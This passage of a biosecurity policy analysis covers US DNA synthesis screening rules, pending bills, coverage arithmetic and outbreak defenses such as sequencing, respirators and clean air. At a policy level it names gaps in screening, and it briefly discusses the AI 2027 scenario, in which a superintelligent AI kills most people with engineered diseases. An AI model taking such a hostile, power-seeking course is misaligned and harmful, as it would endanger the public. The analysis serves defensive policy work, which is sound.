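Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes the penalties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). A laboratory can lose its funding immediately for a violation and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government.

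Verification is the main improvement. IFP reports that independent testers placed trial orders after the 2024 framework came out and found that some suppliers who claimed to screen did it badly. NIST will now test both screeners and suppliers and maintain the list of sequences of concern, which has so far differed between suppliers. But the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. In *Science* coverage quoted by Wang (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move to verification real progress but doubts that the funding is certain and says NIST has a great deal to do in a short time.

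### Buyers without federal money

NSTM-6 applies only to people and organizations that take federal life-science funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. An attacker is even less likely to hold a federal grant, so the policy directly binds the least worrying buyers. It affects everyone else only if suppliers decide that screening all customers is simpler than screening some. Many probably will, but a company that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen and can undercut those that do.

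Two bipartisan bills would close this gap. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen, and would use audits and test orders to check compliance, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The Commerce Department would write the rules. H.R. 10197 followed in the House on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither has become law, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. A narrower bill on technical standards, H.R. 3029, has passed the House but would not require anyone to screen.

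A law would also last longer than NSTM-6, which any later president can rewrite.

Other governments are at a similar stage. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024 and has since made mandatory screening a priority. The European Union has included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, which otherwise mostly loosens regulation, and New Zealand has introduced a bill. IFP wrote in June 2026 that no government had yet put a mandate into effect. About a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, where some leading suppliers screen voluntarily.

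US rules may affect some of these companies anyway. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep American customers. At least one supplier, in Germany, bought better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for US grants.

### What an 80% target would achieve

Sentinel Bio thinks synthetic DNA is the best place in the whole chain to stop an attacker. With its research partners, it compared DNA with more than 200 other possible control points, from pipettes to safety cabinets. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and a DNA order, unlike an order for pipettes, reveals something about the buyer's purpose. The market is also fairly concentrated, with roughly 200 companies making gene-length DNA. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid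 synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at more than 700 worldwide when other suppliers are included, and only a small fraction of those have screening that outsiders can identify.

Sentinel's goals for 2030 are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get, and attackers to remain unsure which suppliers are lax.

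Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those catch a dangerous order. The share of suppliers that would stop the order is

0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, or 72%.

A buyer who picks one supplier at random therefore fails 72% of the time. But a buyer who can keep trying does much better. With three random attempts and no consequences for failing, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%. Refusing orders is not enough, then, and a refusal has to lead to something. If each refusal has a 50% chance of ending the project, because the police investigate or the buyer loses their nerve, the chance of eventual success is

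0.28 ÷ (1 − 0.72 × 0.5) = 0.44, or 44%.

By the same formula, screening achieves little when few suppliers do it. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% cuts the buyer's chance of success only from 95% to 90%, while going from 80% to 90% cuts it from 44% to 32%. In Sentinel's own, more detailed model, screening likewise has almost no benefit at low coverage, but the benefit grows rapidly once more than 50% to 60% of suppliers screen. This is a good argument for a legal mandate over gradual voluntary adoption.

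All of this assumes that the buyer doesn't know which suppliers screen. A buyer who does know will go straight to one that doesn't, whether such suppliers make up 20% of the market or 2%. Sentinel therefore argues for keeping buyers uncertain. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison somewhat overstates how well screening would deter an attacker, because a car thief steals repeatedly, so even a small risk per theft adds up, while someone planning a single attack may need only one successful purchase.

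NSTM-6 also reduces this uncertainty. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Grant holders need the list to comply, but it also helps an attacker narrow the search for a supplier that doesn't screen, even though some unlisted companies will screen anyway. A law covering every supplier would largely remove the problem, because an attacker would have to assume that any company selling in the United States might screen. This seems a stronger reason to pass one of the bills than the 25% of pathogen research that NSTM-6 doesn't cover.

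### Ways around the suppliers

A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that screening software could miss DNA orders for AI-redesigned proteins, and that an update fixed most of the problem. IFP thinks such evasion will matter eventually but is not the most urgent problem, because a buyer doesn't need to disguise an order from a company that doesn't screen orders.

Sentinel has argued harder for screening than any other organization, but its staff have since become less confident in it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, published the day after NSTM-6, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian write that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because scientists have become better at assembling genomes from short pieces of DNA. They also think that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless someone updates them. They expect to fix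 these problems, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped.

Screening orders as short as 50 nucleotides helps, but Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom Wang also quotes, still sees a gap below that length. Short DNA reveals less about its purpose, so a lower threshold would require better software to avoid flagging many harmless orders. Up to five times as many companies make short DNA as make gene-length DNA.

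Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. Few laboratories have them and the machines are still limited, but manufacturers are working toward longer sequences. NSTM-6 covers new machines, but for those already in use it only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. As of November 2026, Sentinel knew of nobody working full-time on securing these machines, although building in controls now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later.

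Screening also cannot stop anyone from using pathogens taken from nature or from laboratory stocks. IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, so screening would not have stopped any past attack, including the anthrax letters. Someone who already has a live pathogen can modify it without ordering a genome, and Sentinel now considers collections of live pathogens about as important to secure as DNA. Screening matters most for viruses that are hard to find, such as smallpox, and for designs not found in nature.

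Screening also does little to stop state programs, because a government can make its own DNA or order it through a respectable institute that would pass any customer check. It mainly guards against individuals and small groups.

Screening looks like good value for that purpose. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of benefit for every £1 spent on mandatory screening. IFP gives the net gain as £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies costs of roughly £60 million a year and benefits of roughly £210 million. Most of the benefit comes from preventing pandemics, so its size depends on the same uncertain estimates of risk as everything else in this field. If the true benefit were a third of the estimate, or £70 million a year, it would still slightly exceed the cost.

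Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins supports screening but calls it one tool among many, since there are plenty of ways to alter a pathogen without making its DNA from scratch. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

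## Detecting, slowing and treating an outbreak

Respirators, clean air and early detection help whatever the source of an outbreak, as Gronvall points out about vaccines and hospitals. These defenses don't require anyone to judge in advance who is dangerous or what a new AI model can do.

### The case for defenses first

Vitalik Buterin named this idea d/acc in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands for defense, and also for decentralization and democracy. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as systems that clean indoor air.

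He later applied the idea to a much harder case, AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, mainly with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly where they are. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, instant notice of infection threefold and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. The combined cut would be 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would be just enough, but a tenfold cut, the low end of his range, would not.

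Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, also prefers armor where feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armor. He also fears that whoever controls the leading AI would already have too much power, and that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. He agrees that slower AI progress would leave more room for defenses. His main objections concern a hostile superintelligence and apply much less to a terrorist with a chatbot, since governments and drug companies can use AI at least as good as the terrorist's.

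Even Buterin would not rely on defense alone. He also wants to slow the development of superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and to make AI companies more transparent. He disagrees with many advocates of restriction about open-weight models, because he thinks defense becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else.

Kevin Esvelt's 2022 paper "Delay, Detect, Defend" gives restriction a larger role. Its "Delay" measures include universal DNA synthesis screening and a treaty against research that identifies viruses able to cause pandemics. These are meant to allow time for developing sequencing that can detect any pathogen, and protective equipment and clean air systems good enough to prevent nearly all infections.

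The most detailed defensive plan comes from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *The four pillars*, which he published in October 2025, covers protective equipment, buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. He argues that any list of likely pathogens will be incomplete, but that every pathogen has to enter a body to do harm and spread widely to cause a catastrophe. He thinks the first three parts might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast reported that Snyder-Beattie's team expects the plan to cut the worst biological risks by at least half. Snyder-Beattie still puts prevention first and describes the plan as a backup.

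In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience has asked for both stronger biodefenses and regulation. In *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) urged the government to keep up its funding, set measurable targets, gather better evidence on measures other than drugs, and pursue regulation of synthesis screening. For specialized biological models, the Centre at first recommended voluntary guidelines, arguing that nobody understood the risks well enough to regulate. In *ADAPT*, Palya and Nelson (2026) proposed a five-year program costing $65 million to $80 million to build screening software that recognizes what a sequence does, even when it looks unlike any known threat.

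Several of these plans share people and funders, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Coefficient Giving, whose *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* fund has given more than $260 million in over 140 grants, partly funds the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

### Finding a pathogen nobody is looking for

An ordinary laboratory test checks for one pathogen or a short list of them. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a new pathogen. A SecureBio team uses it on sewage and on samples from aircraft. If a sequence resembles nothing seen before and its share of the samples keeps doubling, analysts have enough reason to investigate, even if they don't know what the sequence does.

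The benefit is time. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier means catching it three doublings sooner:

2^(15/5) = 2³ = 8.

Health officials would face one eighth as many cases, say 1,000 instead of 8,000. That could decide whether they can still trace contacts.

Some of the best recent evidence on detection comes from British hospitals. According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* implementation report (2026), 18 National Health Service sites, out of a planned maximum of 30, were setting up or running metagenomic services for severe respiratory illness. These services took an average of seven hours to reach a diagnosis, compared with two to three days for standard tests. A national platform that pools hospital data found a suspected cause in over 90% of about 900 samples between October 2025 and March 2026.

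Those samples came from hospital patients, whose infections are much easier to find than traces of a rare virus in a city's sewage. Britain's new wastewater monitoring system covers 31 sites, but it has supported tests that target 12 priority pathogens and would miss a new one.

Snyder-Beattie thinks a good initial detection program would cost less than $100 million a year. His goal is to recognize any new pathogen at least a month before most people in the world would have caught it. He calculates that if infections double every three days, this means detecting the pathogen when about 0.1% of people have been infected. By then, about eight million people would have been infected. A warning at that point would be extremely valuable for a virus that spreads silently and kills years later, but if the virus killed within days, hospitals would have raised the alarm long before.

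An alarm is also useful only if someone acts on it. Raj Panjabi describes how his team handled this in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026). In 2023, H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi said to wait, because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases. If the trigger had been met, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Money for sequencing should therefore come with written triggers and someone who has the authority and budget to respond.

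### Respirators for essential workers

During a severe pandemic most people could stay at home for a while, but someone would still have to run power plants, water systems and hospitals. Snyder-Beattie wants to give these workers elastomeric respirators, reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. His comparison shows why:

| Equipment | Cut in inhaled particles | Price | Cost per person per day over six months |
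|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 mask | 10 to 100 times | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 times | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 times | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |

Over six months, the reusable mask costs no more than a supply of disposable ones and protects much better. If two people each wear one that cuts particles by a factor of 100 in both directions, the number of particles passing between them falls by a factor of 100 × 100 = 10,000. But many current models let exhaled air out through an unfiltered valve, so buyers would have to check for one.

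Estimates of how many US workers would need protection range from 12 million to 45 million. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion, or about $200 million a year over a ten-year storage life. Snyder-Beattie's target is 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. That may be possible, since some overseas manufacturers already advertise prices below $5. A large trial order would be a better test of whether that price is achievable than another estimate.

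The protection figures assume a good fit and constant use. Snyder-Beattie expects people to manage this if infection means certain death, which seems right. They would probably be less careful with a disease like COVID-19. Everyone also has to take the mask off to eat, so workers need somewhere safe to do that. He wants most critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours, so respirators would have to be stockpiled near them, and the workers would need to have practiced using one.

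None of this requires new science. The obstacle is that, as Richard Moulange told 80,000 Hours, nobody wants to buy something they hope never to use, store it for 20 years and then replace it.

### Cleaner indoor air

Clean air is easier to justify because it would also prevent colds and flu every winter. Ventilation and filters remove pathogens from a room. Far-UVC, a short-wavelength ultraviolet light, is meant to inactivate them in the air while people are present. In a 2022 experiment by Eadie and colleagues, far-UVC lamps cut live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. The experiment did not measure infections between people, which also happen at close range and in places without lamps.

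A measure can fall well short of 98% and still be useful. Suppose each patient infects three others, and two independent measures, such as cleaner air and masks, each cut transmission by 45%. Each patient then infects

3 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.9 others,

and the outbreak shrinks. With only one of the measures the number is 1.65, and it keeps growing. The margin is thin. If each measure achieved 40% instead, the number would be about 1.08 and cases would slowly rise. The calculation also assumes that both measures reach everyone. If the people in well-ventilated offices are also the ones with good masks, the virus can keep spreading among those who have neither.

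Moulange points out that protecting people this way could mean refitting every building in the world, so Snyder-Beattie is also interested in emergency measures. One is triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that seems to kill airborne pathogens as a vapor and to be safe to breathe. US factories already make enough to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously, but he wants more studies of its safety and effectiveness. Another is a guide that would let ordinary people turn a building into a shelter within two weeks, using household or stockpiled materials. He would spend $5 million to $10 million a year finding out whether that works.

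In Europe, CFG's *Reinforcing biosecurity* similarly proposes far-UVC, elastomeric respirators and glycol vapors to limit transmission until vaccines arrive. For now, trials that count infections in ordinary schools, offices and care homes seem a better use of money than installing far-UVC lamps everywhere.

### Vaccines and antivirals

Under the 100 Days Mission, governments and drug companies aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year, which was a record. But if cases double every five days, they would double 20 times in 100 days, roughly a millionfold increase, though a real epidemic would run out of people to infect before then. Even with a vaccine that fast, other measures would therefore have to slow the outbreak first.

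AI can speed up vaccine design, but design is no longer the slow part. According to Moulange, scientists designed the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine in about a week, perhaps even a weekend, but safety testing and mass production took around nine months. Better computer predictions of toxicity might help with safety testing, although an attacker could use the same predictions to look for harmful molecules. In an emergency, researchers could also run challenge trials, in which healthy volunteers agree to be infected. Governments could settle the ethics and paperwork for such trials now.

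Moulange would rather have vaccines ready in advance that work against a whole family of viruses. In a partial precedent, governments used stockpiled smallpox vaccine against mpox, and it gave useful protection, though less than a dedicated vaccine would have. Several multi-strain vaccines are now in mid- or late-stage trials. The British government reports that a University of Cambridge team has developed the first entirely AI-designed vaccine, aimed at coronaviruses as a group. A broad vaccine will usually protect less well against any one virus than a vaccine made for it, but soldiers and essential workers could receive it before an attack, when no specific vaccine exists.

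Broad-spectrum antivirals are further away. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on them, but Moulange notes that most of the agency's programs aren't expected to deliver results for at least ten years, and that many will fail.

An attacker who knows what is in the stockpile can choose a pathogen it doesn't cover. Moulange replies that about 26 families of viruses are known to infect people, so a vaccine against an entire family removes many options. A state might look beyond those families, but few others could. The attacker's ability to switch pathogens is also the best argument for respirators and clean air, which don't depend on identifying the virus. Moulange, who generally thinks biology favors the attacker, says this argument has partly persuaded him, though making a pathogen is still much cheaper than defending against one.

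US policy has moved away from mRNA, one of the fastest ways to make vaccines. In August 2025 the health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Britain has since opened a Moderna center to make mRNA vaccines at scale.

### Who has agreed to pay

Most defenses take years to build, so it makes sense to keep filters on AI models in the meantime and start with defenses that already exist. A government could order respirators this year, while refitting buildings and developing antivirals will take much longer.

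Funding is a bigger problem. AI companies have to consider legal liability and their reputations, but nobody has to buy respirators for power-plant workers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out in the comments on Kokotajlo's post that even COVID-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast, preemptive defenses.

In the 2024 fiscal year, the US Congress gave about $1 billion to BARDA, the agency that funds development of medical countermeasures, $825 million to Project BioShield, which buys them, and $980 million to the Strategic National Stockpile. These programs mostly pay for drugs, vaccines and supplies, so their budgets are a poor measure of spending on sequencing or clean air. Snyder-Beattie's respirators would cost about half of one year's stockpile budget. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called in July for investment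 in AI-assisted surveillance, countermeasures and ways of tracing an attack to its source, but proposed no amounts.

Britain has committed around £1 billion to a pandemic strategy that includes vaccines, surveillance and protective equipment, and has announced over £1.83 billion for national biosecurity centers. COVID-19 cost the British government an estimated £376 billion, so the £1 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another loss that large by about 0.3 percentage points. Keir Starmer's government made these plans and has since left office, so its successor may change them.

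OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in June, promises help with countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and preparedness. It is firmest about access to OpenAI's own products. The company has opened a route for trusted government users and says it will give other vetted defenders access to GPT-Rosalind and later models. It also promises to publish high-level findings and keep supporting independent evaluations. The plan sets no budget, deadline or numerical target, and it leaves governments to fund testing facilities and manufacturing. Moulange had already complained about similar promises from the company in 2025. He knew biosecurity specialists who had asked OpenAI and its competitors for computing credits or less restricted models, and he thought the response had been lacking. The new plan would address his complaint if outsiders could count how many defenders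 got access and see what they built with it.

In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report published in August, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers will be less inclined to try if they expect an attack to fail or to be traced to them. They want Congress to require a national monitoring system, with legal standards for coverage and speed of detection, and to pay for it through a Biological Early Warning Trust Fund. The fund would run for several years at a time, match what states and cities spend, and release emergency money automatically when an outbreak met set conditions. They would combine this with restrictions, requiring biological testing of advanced AI models before release, tighter controls on sensitive data and mandatory synthesis screening. None of these recommendations is binding unless Congress or a federal agency adopts it.
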